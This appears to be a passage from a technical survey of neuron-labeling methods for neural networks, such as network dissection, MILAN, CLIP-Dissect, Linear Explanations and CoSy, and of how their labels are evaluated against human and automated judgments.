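The most direct contest between free text and network dissection on hidden units comes from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. When Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN on networks left out of its training, they also labeled the units with network dissection and with Mu and Andreas's logical formulas. The table gives each method's BERTScore against the human descriptions, and the last column gives the score of people's descriptions against one another:

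| Network | Formulas | Network dissection | MILAN | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

MILAN scores highest on every network, beating network dissection by 0.09 to 0.16. Although network dissection is known for rigid labels, its labels for both versions of ResNet-152 are closer to the human descriptions than those descriptions are to one another.

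Some of MILAN's lead comes from how the comparison works. Hernandez and colleagues ran network dissection without its texture concepts, which ruled out labels such as "lined" and "veined" that the method gave to early units in Oikarinen and Weng's experiment. BERTScore also penalizes one-word labels, because it tries to match every word in the human description. One person described an AlexNet unit as "legs of birds and animals". The label "leg" would name the right part but leave "birds" and "animals" without a close match. MILAN, by contrast, learned its phrasing from descriptions that the same pool of workers wrote for other networks.

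The formulas' scores are even harder to interpret. Mu and Andreas found that longer formulas fit a unit's activations better than single concepts do, yet here they score close to zero. Hernandez and colleagues give two reasons. Network dissection had a larger vocabulary in this test, because its masks came from several segmentation models, while the formulas used only ADE20K's annotations. The search for formulas could also combine up to three concepts without any penalty for length, which added words that people had not used. A label like "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" also reads nothing like a human description, even if it covers the right regions, so the near-zero scores don't show that the formulas were wrong about the units.

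It may seem odd that MILAN can agree with people better than they agree with each other. The explanation is that a typical answer is closer to most answers than two random answers are to each other. With numbers, this is easy to show. If people's answers A and B are independent, with mean μ and variance σ², then

average of (A − B)² = 2σ², while average of (A − μ)² = σ²

A model that always gives the mean of people's answers matches one person's answer with half the squared error of a second person, even though it has no extra information. Descriptions have no exact mean, but a short phrase made of common words is similar. MILAN's labels are consistent with this, since they are shorter than the human descriptions and use a much smaller vocabulary. In an extreme case of the same effect, Bai and colleagues found that labeling every unit "depictions" scored higher than MILAN.

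The scoring may add to the gap. Each unit has three human descriptions, and Hernandez and colleagues do not say how they combined them. If they scored MILAN against the closest of the three but averaged over pairs of people for the last column, MILAN's scores would be higher for that reason alone.

For these reasons, the agreement between people is not an upper limit, and exceeding it does not mean that MILAN describes units better than a person does. But the table shows that MILAN's labels are closer to the typical human description than network dissection's.

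### Output units with known answers

Oikarinen and Weng's 267 units belong to the output layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. The network has 365 output units, one per scene category, and 267 of the category names also appear in Broden, the annotated dataset behind network dissection. Both methods used Broden's images and Broden's list of concepts:

| | CLIP-Dissect | Network dissection |
|---|---|---|
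| Exactly the right name | 58.05% | 43.82% |
| Similarity in meaning to the right name | 0.70 | 0.67 |

This is the clearest evidence that CLIP-Dissect's matching can be better than overlap, because both methods used the same concept list and images. CLIP-Dissect did better without using Broden's annotations. The two methods' labels differed only slightly in how close they were in meaning to the correct ones, so some of network dissection's wrong labels were probably close to correct.

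Oikarinen and Weng consider the test favorable to network dissection because Broden covers so many of the Places365 categories. But the test also puts network dissection at a disadvantage, because these output units, like those in INVERT's ImageNet tests, have no activation map for it to use. The result therefore applies to scenes, and the methods could rank differently for units that respond to wheels or wings.

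Their tests on ImageNet's output units are less clean but show how much the vocabulary matters. Broden lacks most of ImageNet's class names, so Oikarinen and Weng measured only how similar each label was in meaning to the class name:

| Method | Probing images | Concept set | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | ImageNet | None | 0.28 |
| Network dissection | Broden | Broden | 0.30 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Broden | 20,000 words | 0.39 |
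| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | Broden | 0.42 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 10,000 words | 0.47 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 20,000 words | 0.53 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | The 1,000 class names | 0.97 |

With Broden's list, CLIP-Dissect scores 0.42 and network dissection 0.30. The images alone, rather than better matching, could account for this difference of 0.12. CLIP-Dissect used ImageNet's photographs, which show the classes that the units stand for, and network dissection did not. With the 20,000-word list, the same change of images raised CLIP-Dissect's score by 0.13.

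The effect of vocabulary is easier to isolate, because the last four rows differ only in the concept set. CLIP-Dissect nearly always finds the right name when it is available, so most of its errors with the other lists come from having to choose a substitute. The list of class names is artificial, though, since nobody has a list of correct names for hidden units.

A longer list also gives a wrong concept more chances to fit the images by luck. Yan and colleagues' theory suggests that this cost is small. For accuracy as the similarity measure, they show that with probability 1 − δ, every concept's measured score lies within

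√[log(2|C|/δ) / (2n)]

of its true value, where n is the number of images and |C| the number of concepts. At δ = 0.05, going from Broden's 1,197 concepts to 20,000 words widens this margin by only about 12%, because the size of the list enters through a logarithm. The bound covers luck in the choice of images. It does not cover CLIP's own mistakes, such as confusing blue with underwater scenes.

MILAN scores slightly below network dissection in this test when a general sentence encoder measures similarity, although it was clearly ahead on human descriptions. When Oikarinen and Weng used CLIP's text encoder instead, MILAN scored 0.71 and network dissection 0.69, so the two are effectively tied on these units. Human-like descriptions do not help much when the correct answer is a narrow class name, and Oikarinen and Weng found that MILAN's descriptions were often too generic.

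### Whether output units can stand in for hidden ones

Output units have known answers, but each has learned a single nameable category, which is not true of hidden units. CLIP-Dissect's 95% accuracy on ImageNet's output units is therefore a poor guide to its labels for hidden ones. In the human ratings that Oikarinen and Weng used to set their cutoff, where 1 means that every label matches, the labels for hidden units averaged:

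| Network | First layer | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

Here "layer" means one of the five stages at which Oikarinen and Weng read out the networks. Label quality varies greatly with depth, which a test on output units can't show. Even the high ratings for the first layer need some caution, since raters could accept a label like "underwater" for a unit that responds only to blue.

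Oikarinen and Weng did run one comparison on hidden units that doesn't rely on human judgment. It tests whether the label of a single unit is enough to guess the class of an image. The network, a ResNet-50, first assigns the image to a class c. The procedure then finds the unit in the last hidden layer that contributed most to this decision:

k = the unit j with the highest W(c, j) · A(j)

where A(j) is the unit's average activation on the image and W(c, j) is the weight that connects it to class c. Finally, it guesses the class whose name is closest in meaning to unit k's label. Suppose the network classifies a photograph as a school bus. If the label of unit k is "buses", the closest class name is probably "school bus", and the guess is right. If the label is "vehicles", the closest name may well be "recreational vehicle".

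Class guesses based on CLIP-Dissect's labels were right for 10.28% of the images, compared with 3.36% for network dissection and 2.31% for MILAN. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. Oikarinen and Weng did not expect high figures, because the unit with the largest contribution often responds to something other than the class.

The methods rank in the same order as on ImageNet's output units when a general sentence encoder measures similarity, which is some evidence that those units can stand in for the last hidden layer. But both tests are biased toward labels that resemble class names. If a unit helps the network recognize zebras by responding to stripes, this test counts "zebra" as correct instead of the right label, "stripes". CLIP-Dissect also had a far larger vocabulary than network dissection, so the test can't show whether a higher score comes from better matching or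 a better vocabulary.

In Bai and colleagues' study, crowd workers rated CLIP-Dissect's labels for hidden units higher than network dissection's on both networks, by 0.53 points on the ImageNet network but only 0.19 on the Places365 one. Network dissection takes its labels from Broden's list, which suits Places365 better than ImageNet, so the smaller gap on Places365 fits the idea that vocabulary accounts for much of the difference between the methods.

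Another study suggests that free text does not in itself make a label better. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers judge how well labels from the most popular methods matched the activations of units in two vision models, across the full range of images and not just those that activated a unit most strongly. The best labels overall came from Linear Explanations, which describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". It outperformed recent methods in which a language model writes the description. The weights let a label express that a unit responds to several things to different degrees, which a short phrase seldom does.

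### Which labels suit which units

For colors and textures, network dissection is often the safer choice. Oikarinen and Weng, who developed CLIP-Dissect, describe network dissection as good at detecting low-level concepts, for which CLIP-Dissect tends to give labels such as "snorkeling" and "zebra". MILAN avoids this error in several of the examples because its training data contain many descriptions of color and line.

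But the evidence for this preference is mostly selected examples, and an older result suggests the opposite. In Bau and colleagues' 2017 study, crowd workers accepted only a minority of network dissection's labels for AlexNet's first layer. Network dissection seems to label simple patterns well when they are on its concept list, but it has no suitable label for those that aren't.

The argument that masks help distinguish parts of objects, such as a bird's head and wing, is convincing, but no experiment has compared the methods on units known to respond to parts.

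The advantage of open-vocabulary labels is clearest for activities and fine-grained categories. In a random sample of hidden units, CLIP-Dissect found labels such as "graduating" and "nursery" in later layers, where network dissection failed on concepts missing from its dataset, Broden. Results for scenes are mixed, since Broden includes many scenes and both methods labeled unit 432 "attic", but CLIP-Dissect identified more of the scene categories in the Places365 test.

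A larger vocabulary can also distinguish units that a short list gives the same label. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* points out that network dissection links up to 37 units of one ResNet to the concept "airplane". Some of these units may be near-duplicates, but others may respond to particular aircraft or to airplanes seen from one side, and the shared label doesn't show these differences.

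More specific labels are not always more accurate, though. For unit 483 of the ResNet-18, network dissection gives "water" and CLIP-Dissect gives "kayaking". If the unit responds to any lake or river, the broader label is right, and the narrower one reflects what people were doing in the photographs that activated it most. Testing the unit on photographs of empty lakes would help to show which label is right.

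## Is one phrase drawn from the strongest images enough?

MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and most methods that describe units with a language model assume that the images that activate a unit most strongly show what it does, and that one phrase can express it. MILAN uses 15 images per unit and CLIP-Dissect uses 100, often out of 50,000.

### The case for the strongest images

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* defends the choice by citing earlier work where exemplars alone were enough to find units that trigger a particular class or ways to fool a network. Short labels are also practical because a user can search thousands of them for "text" or "face", which is harder with long formulas.

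Strong activations also have more effect on the network's output, image for image. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each unit of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on every validation image. They averaged the two changes to get the unit's impact on that image, I(x). The share of the total impact that comes from the strongest images is then

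share = Σ |I(x)| over the strongest images / Σ |I(x)| over all images

If every image mattered equally, the strongest 10% would account for 10% of the impact. The results were:

| Strongest images included | First layer | Last group of layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (as in MILAN) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 0.2% (as in CLIP-Dissect) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
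| 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

An image among a unit's top 100 matters about ten times as much as an average image in the last group of layers, but only 1.6 times as much in the first layer. There are so few of these images, though, that they account for very little of what a unit does. Oikarinen and Weng conclude that a label should describe the whole range of activations. Their measure may overstate the problem because it adds up absolute changes in the loss. Thousands of tiny changes, on images that the network classifies the same way regardless, are counted along with a few decisive ones.

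### What weaker activations add

In their earlier work on CLIP-Dissect, Oikarinen and Weng tested whether their labels also fit images that activated a unit less strongly. They took units with especially clear labels and sampled images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of activations. The labels fit the first sample well, but many images in the other two were only loosely related to the label, though this was less of a problem for color labels.

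This drift does not prove that the units have further meanings. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, which is 0.1% of the total. Even a perfect zebra detector would have only zebras in its top 0.1% and other things in the rest of its top 1%, however weakly it responded to them. Oikarinen and Weng give a similar explanation. Colors don't have this problem because far more photographs contain red than contain zebras.

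The case against using only the top images is stronger when a unit's weaker activations have their own pattern. Unit 136 in the last group of layers of a ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dogs and similar animals. Methods that use only the top images miss the dogs, so someone relying on their labels would not expect the unit to respond to dogs.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, looked for such patterns systematically. They split each unit's activations into five ranges, as La Rosa and Gilpin later did with open-vocabulary masks, and searched for the best three-concept formula for each range. Some formulas, such as "black OR blue OR grey", are default labels. An untrained network gets labels like this in every range, so they indicate that the activations match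 nothing in particular. In a ResNet-18, 93% of units had only a default label in the lowest range, compared with 37% in the second, 1% in the third and none in the top two.

Methods that use only the strongest images therefore lose little by ignoring the weakest activations, but the middle ranges contain information. Sometimes this information refines the same idea, as in unit 455, where higher ranges correspond to streets in increasingly specific settings, so "street" would be a fair label. Unit 368 is harder to summarize because its ranges match windmills, closets and amusement parks.

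La Rosa and colleagues also found that lower activations often cover the area around the object that the higher ones detect. Some of this may be an artifact, because enlarging a small activation map by interpolation puts a ring of intermediate values around every peak, and the search then labels that ring.

La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in the full range of activations. Mu and Andreas had found 31% when they looked only at the highest activations. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a unit with five labels has more chances to include an unrelated one. La Rosa and colleagues also warn that the judgments are subjective.

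### The same neuron, a different dataset

Even if only the strongest activations mattered, the exemplars could mislead, because they depend on the probing set. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed this with BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a vector. They treated each of the 768 numbers in its final layer's output as a neuron and looked for the sentences that activated it most. For neuron 221, the answer changed with the source:

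| Source | What the strongest sentences have in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | They ask about the meaning of a song |
| Passages from Wikipedia | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Online novels | Someone takes out a document, a card or a walkie-talkie |

Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets, yet anyone who saw only one row would probably think they had understood the neuron.

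Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were those that most strongly activated a neuron, those that most strongly activated a random direction in BERT's vector space, or a random selection. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the randomly selected sets. A clear pattern was therefore no evidence that the neuron itself had a special meaning.

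Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to geometry. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences farthest in any direction are likely to come from one cluster and share a theme. The four datasets also occupy different parts of the space, and a simple classifier could tell them apart, so the cluster farthest in a given direction differs from one dataset to another.

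The comparison with random directions may be less damaging for vision units. A transformer's output has no activation function that treats each coordinate separately, so training does little to make single coordinates meaningful. Convolutional units usually have such a function. In a vision transformer, Oikarinen and Weng found that CLIP-Dissect's labels predicted output coordinates much worse (correlation 0.03) than they predicted neurons inside the same layer (0.17). Labels for vision units still depend on the dataset, as the "pool table" label in La Rosa and Gilpin's bird classifier showed. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking every interpretation on several datasets.

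### Dog faces and cupcakes

Using more images or a better probing set does not help if the exemplars show two different things. For example, MILAN's label for the polysemantic unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes.

A common explanation is superposition. A network may need to represent more features than it has units, so some features share a unit. Sharing does little harm if the features seldom appear together, because later layers can use other units to tell whether the picture shows a dog or a cupcake. A label that names only one of the two leaves out the other, while a label broad enough for both, such as "brown objects", also fits many images that don't activate the unit.

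However, a unit may look polysemantic only because nobody has named the feature it responds to. Dog faces and cupcakes can both be round and brown with a few dark spots. If the unit responds to that appearance, it has a single meaning, which a list of the two objects would leave out.

### A weighted sum of concepts

Linear Explanations, the method that Oikarinen and Weng proposed in 2024, drops both assumptions. It describes a unit's activation on an image x as a weighted sum:

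s(x) = w₁ · P(c₁|x) + w₂ · P(c₂|x) + ...

P(c|x) is the probability that image x shows concept c, and the weights say how strongly each concept activates the unit. For one unit of the ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect's label was "aquarium", while MILAN's was "digital signs and fire signs". The linear explanation covers both:

| | Digital clock | Darkness | Aquarium | Diving | Fluorescent | Constant term |
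|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3.36 | 4.00 | 4.35 | 4.86 | 5.43 | 0.40 |

Suppose a photograph shows a digital clock with probability 0.9, darkness with probability 0.5, and none of the other concepts. The predicted activation is 3.36 × 0.9 + 4.00 × 0.5 + 0.40, or about 5.4. A photograph with none of the five concepts gets 0.40. The concepts overlap, and a picture of an aquarium may also count as fluorescent, so no single weight gives the unit's response to aquariums.

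The probabilities can come from existing image labels or from SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. SigLIP scores each concept separately, which suits photographs that show several things at once better than CLIP's softmax, where raising one concept's probability lowers the others'. Two constants, fitted on labeled ImageNet photographs, convert SigLIP's similarity scores into probabilities.

To find the weights, the method first minimizes

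Σₓ (Σᵢ wᵢ P(cᵢ|x) − q(x))² + λ (0.99 Σᵢ |wᵢ| + 0.005 Σᵢ wᵢ²)

where q(x) is the unit's real activation, averaged over the activation map. The first part measures the prediction error over all the training images, including those that barely activate the unit. The second part penalizes large weights and pushes most of them to zero.

This usually leaves more concepts than a person would want to read, so a greedy search shortens the list. It tries the ten concepts with the highest weights and keeps the one that predicts the unit best, then repeats this step to add to the concepts already chosen. The search stops at ten concepts, or earlier if another concept would raise the correlation on separate validation images by less than 0.02. After half an hour of preparation, done once for all units, each unit takes about four seconds.

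Oikarinen and Weng scored the result by simulation, following the OpenAI method for language models. A second, larger SigLIP model received only the explanation and predicted the unit's activation on photographs that had played no part in the fitting. As in that method, the score is a correlation. A label from another method counts as a sum with one concept. For units near the end of each network, the averages were:

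| Network | Network dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Linear, image labels | Linear, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | – | – | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | – | – | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L/32, ImageNet | – | – | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The SigLIP version scores at least about twice as high as CLIP-Dissect. Part of its lead on the ResNet-50 comes from using related models to explain and to simulate. With a CLIP model as the simulator, its score there fell from 0.38 to 0.30, but CLIP-Dissect's also fell, to 0.17. *LINE* (2026) presents a newer labeling method and still uses the simulation test with the same SigLIP simulator.

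Having several concepts probably explains only part of the gain. On ViT-B/16, the score doubles even though the explanations average only 1.8 concepts. Much of the improvement there probably comes from choosing concepts that fit all the images instead of the top 100. On the VGG-16, the explanations average six concepts, which suggests that its units are more mixed.

Most of the variance in a unit's activation remains unexplained, since a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of it. Linear Explanations reached only 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect 0.02 on the ablation score, where 1 means that the simulated activations can replace the real ones without changing the network's loss. The method also ignores location, and Oikarinen and Weng think this is part of the reason it does worse in early layers.

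### Several descriptions per unit

PRISM gives each unit five free-text descriptions instead of one. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), by Kopf and others who had worked on CoSy, applies the method only to language models. PRISM takes 1,000 text excerpts spread over the top 1% of a neuron's activations, groups them into five clusters by meaning, and has Gemini 1.5 Pro describe each cluster. If the five descriptions are similar, the neuron probably has one meaning. OpenAI's researchers had thought one GPT-2 XL neuron might be monosemantic, but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

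To test a description, a language model generates texts that match it, and the AUC compares the neuron's activations on these with those on ordinary texts. For GPT-2 XL, the averages were:

| Descriptions | AUC |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's single explanation | 0.64 |
| PRISM, average of the five | 0.65 |
| PRISM, best of the five | 0.85 |
| Five descriptions of other neurons, average | 0.52 |
| Five descriptions of other neurons, best | 0.65 |

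PRISM's 0.85 is the score for the best of five descriptions, while OpenAI's 0.64 comes from a single explanation. The best of five descriptions taken from other neurons scores 0.65, so the fairer comparison is between 0.85 and 0.65, which is still a clear gain. The average PRISM description is no better than OpenAI's, so the gain comes from covering more of what a neuron does rather than describing each part more accurately. PRISM also uses only the top 1% of activations, so it would probably miss a weaker role, such as unit 136's response to dogs.

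### Changing the unit instead of the label

Oikarinen and Weng suspect that much of the remaining error comes from units that have no simple description. A better label can't fix that, but choosing different units might. Sparse autoencoders are meant to give each feature a single meaning, so that one phrase would be enough to describe it.

Results from language models suggest that autoencoder features can be easier to interpret than neurons, but the autoencoder loses some of the information in the activations. *DUNE* (2026) reports an automated interpretability score of 63 for one layer's original neurons in a small Gemma 3 model and 80 for the features of a small autoencoder. That autoencoder preserved only 81% of the variance in the layer's activations. A larger one preserved 89%, but its features scored 73. In the PRISM experiments, however, neurons scored higher than autoencoder features,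 though the two came from different language models.

In vision, the evidence is less direct. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) measured how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another, which needs no labels. On ImageNet, the average similarity was 0.52 for the features of two existing autoencoders, against a baseline of 0.49 for the whole dataset. They then trained a version of CLIP with a much wider, non-negative output. Fewer than 1% of its features were active for a typical input, and the similarity among images that activate the same feature was 0.55 to 0.56. This model classified images as well as an ordinary CLIP trained on the same data but was somewhat worse at matching images to captions. The approach requires training a new network, so it can't explain an existing one.

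Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested labels for autoencoder features. They divided each image into 16 patches and had a captioning model describe every patch. A language model read the captions alongside the feature's activations, wrote an explanation, and used it to predict the activations for other images. Across three kinds of autoencoder, three vision models and three datasets, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

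These scores are not comparable with those of Linear Explanations, because half of the test images were among those that activate the feature most strongly. That should make the test easier, but the captions also lose visual detail, so a low score may reflect a poor caption. Chiaburu and colleagues compared autoencoders only with one another, so their scores do not show whether the features are easier to label than the networks' original units. They found that common measures of autoencoder quality hardly agreed with one another or with the labeling score, so an autoencoder that reconstructs activations almost perfectly may still have features that nobody can describe.

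Autoencoder features can also mislead a describer in a way that convolutional units seldom do. Attention moves information between patches, so a feature may be most active on a patch that did not cause its response. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced activations to the parts of the image that caused them. One CLIP feature peaked on a patch of bare floor, but the cause was a combination of spilled pills and a frowning face. A method that crops or highlights the most active patches would have shown the describer the floor. Han and colleagues found about 14 such features by hand among the first 100 in a late layer, and there were hardly any in early layers.

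### Are neurons cleaner than they look?

Autoencoders are worth using only if the original units are badly mixed, and one study suggests that some are not. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) compared neurons across separately trained transformers, with up to 30 billion parameters for language and 5 billion for vision. They called two neurons a match if each was the other's closest counterpart, judged by the correlation of their activations on the same inputs. In larger models, the matched neurons were more selective, meaning each responded to a narrower and more coherent set of inputs, while the remaining neurons stayed less selective.

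The number of matched neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched ones, so their share falls by 60%. In Dravid and colleagues' explanation, features compete for space, so the most useful ones get their own neurons while a faster-growing number of less useful ones share. One phrase would then suit more neurons in a larger network, but a smaller fraction of the total.

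Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire conjectured in 2026 that neurons may be less tangled than researchers had thought, and may organize information by principles that people can identify. *Neurons Are All You Need* (2026) cites this conjecture when discussing an experiment on a small language model. With a selected 30% of its neurons, the model reached up to 91.5% of the accuracy it had after full training on math problems, while other selections reached at most about 28.5%. This shows that some neurons matter far more than others for a task, but it doesn't show that each neuron has a single meaning.

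La Rosa and colleagues estimate that about 85% of units respond to unrelated things, but this does not rule out the conjecture, because a unit can have one main function and still respond weakly to other things. "Snow" may well describe the main function of unit 136, but the label would still omit the unit's response to dogs.

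## How can a free-text label be tested?

In network dissection, the IoU that selects a label also measures how well the label fits, because Broden has masks for every concept on its list. Nobody has drawn masks for "graduating" or "grass near animals", so free-text labels like these can't be tested this way. To check one, researchers first have to find out which images show what it describes.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* presents almost all published tests as comparisons between two lists with one number per image. In its framework, NeuronEval, one list contains the unit's activations and the other contains the probability that each image shows the concept. Tests differ in the formula that compares the lists, the images they use, and the source of the concept probabilities, which can be people, an image generator, or a model such as SigLIP. The test images should be different from the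 ones the labeling method used, since a label can fit the original images by luck.

### Ratings of the strongest images

The usual test is to show people the images that activate a unit most and ask whether the label fits. Oikarinen and Weng ran a large study of this kind on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. They sampled up to 200 units from each of five layers in two networks. Three workers rated each CLIP-Dissect label against ten images, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. The averages were:

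| Network | First layer | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 3.83 | 3.58 | 3.56 | 3.33 | 3.71 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3.90 | 3.48 | 3.41 | 3.38 | 3.50 |

CLIP-Dissect's labels received an overall average rating of 3.57. For comparison, Oikarinen and Weng gave ten units per layer a random word from the concept set, and these labels averaged 2.61. CLIP-Dissect's labels are clearly better than random words, but by less than one point. Workers evidently gave middling ratings to many labels that had nothing to do with the unit.

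Careful raters also disagree. In the smaller study that Oikarinen and Weng used to set their cutoff for unclear units, the two evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of the units. Most disagreements were mild, and one evaluator answered "yes" and the other "no" for only 2.4% of the units.

### A pet unit and six photographs

A more serious problem is that the strongest images can't reveal that a label is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* illustrates this with six photographs, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary unit is active on the first three, so the right label is "pet". Three scores use the number of images that both activate the unit and show the concept:

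recall = images with both / images that activate the unit

precision = images with both / images that show the concept

IoU = images with both / images with at least one of the two

| Label | Images that show it | Images with both | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 3 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
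| animal | 6 | 3 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because all three images that activate the unit show animals. A rater who sees only those three has no reason to object to the label. The bear, the monkey and the flamingo would show that it is too broad, but they are not among the images that activate the unit most strongly. Precision doesn't penalize labels that are too narrow, so "dog" and "cat" score as well as "pet". Only IoU ranks "pet", the right label, above the others. Network dissection uses the same score, but computes it over pixels instead of whole images.

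Ratings of the strongest images therefore measure recall, and a method could raise its ratings by making its labels vaguer.

### Asking people about the other images

Oikarinen and colleagues ran the first crowd study to score labels across all images. Workers marked the images that showed the concept, and the score was the correlation between these marks and the unit's activations.

The first obstacle was cost. One judgment of one image costs $0.004, so three judgments on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs would cost $600 for a single label. A small random sample is no solution, because most concepts are rare. If 50 of the photographs show zebras, a random sample of 90 will usually contain none. Oikarinen and colleagues instead drew images more often if they were likely to influence the correlation, judging by the unit's activation and SigLIP's estimate of whether the concept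 was present. They then gave each image a weight to correct for how often they drew it:

weight of image x = (1/N) / q(x)

Here N is the number of images in the whole set and q(x) is the probability of drawing x. Sampling with q(x) required about one-thirtieth as many images as uniform sampling for the same accuracy.

The second obstacle was that workers made mistakes in about 13% of their judgments. If they judged all 50,000 photographs once, they would correctly mark about 44 of the 50 zebras and wrongly mark about 6,500 other images. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the judgments with a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 1%, two workers who both say "yes" raise the odds from 1/99 to

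(1/99) × (0.87/0.13)² ≈ 0.45

which is a probability of only 31%. If SigLIP's estimate is the prior and equals 50%, the same two answers give 98%.

With 90 images per label and two workers per image, each label cost 72 cents to test. The whole study of 1,000 labels cost $720, compared with an estimated $108,000 without the two techniques. With the flat 1% prior, which leaves SigLIP's opinion out of the combined judgments, the average correlations were:

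| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, limited to one concept | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.067 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.123 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.077 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.094 |

In Bai and colleagues' study, workers rated labels against the images that most strongly activated the units of a ResNet-50, and Describe-and-Dissect beat CLIP-Dissect by about half a point. In Oikarinen and colleagues' study, the two methods scored the same on the ResNet-50, within the margin of error, and CLIP-Dissect scored well ahead on the transformer. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that language models write overly specific labels when they see only the most strongly activating images, and that their labels vary more in quality. However, the study ran Describe-and-Dissect with a different language model from the original, and its workers were not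 experts, which may favor simple labels.

Linear Explanations scores highest in both columns, even with a single concept. Its score on the transformer rises to 0.238 when the prior comes from SigLIP, but its labels were also chosen partly with SigLIP, so the figures in the table are fairer.

More detailed judgments take people much longer. In a user study by Chiaburu and colleagues, 21 participants looked at the strongest images for two autoencoder features, then predicted a low, medium or high activation for each of 16 patches in ten images. Both features together took them 25 minutes on average.

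### Drawing the label

CoSy, a test by Kopf and colleagues, generates images of the concept instead of searching for them. Stable Diffusion XL makes 50 images from a prompt such as "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the label. The control images are ordinary photographs, usually the validation set of the dataset the network was trained on. CoSy runs both groups through the network, averages each activation map into one number, and compares the groups in two ways.

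The first is AUC, the share of pairs in which the generated image activates the unit more than the control image does. The second is the mean activation difference:

MAD = (mean on generated images − mean on control images) / standard deviation on control images

If the control images have a mean activation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and the generated images have a mean activation of 2.1, the MAD is 4. AUC can't exceed 1, so once nearly every generated image activates the unit more than nearly every control image, only MAD can show that one label's images activate it more than another's.

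Kopf and colleagues first checked the test on output units, whose correct labels are known. For 50 units of a ResNet-18, the true class names had an average AUC of 0.98 and a MAD of 6.46, compared with 0.47 and −0.11 for randomly chosen class names. Results for three other networks were similar. The networks responded slightly more strongly to generated images than to photographs of the same class, but the ranges overlapped heavily. Changing the generator's random seed made almost no difference in a check on six classes.

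These checks show that CoSy can distinguish a right label from an unrelated one, but not that it can distinguish closely related labels such as "pet" and "dog", which is the harder and more common problem.

Kopf and colleagues then tested labels for 50 hidden units near the end of each of six networks. The average AUCs were:

| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
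| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
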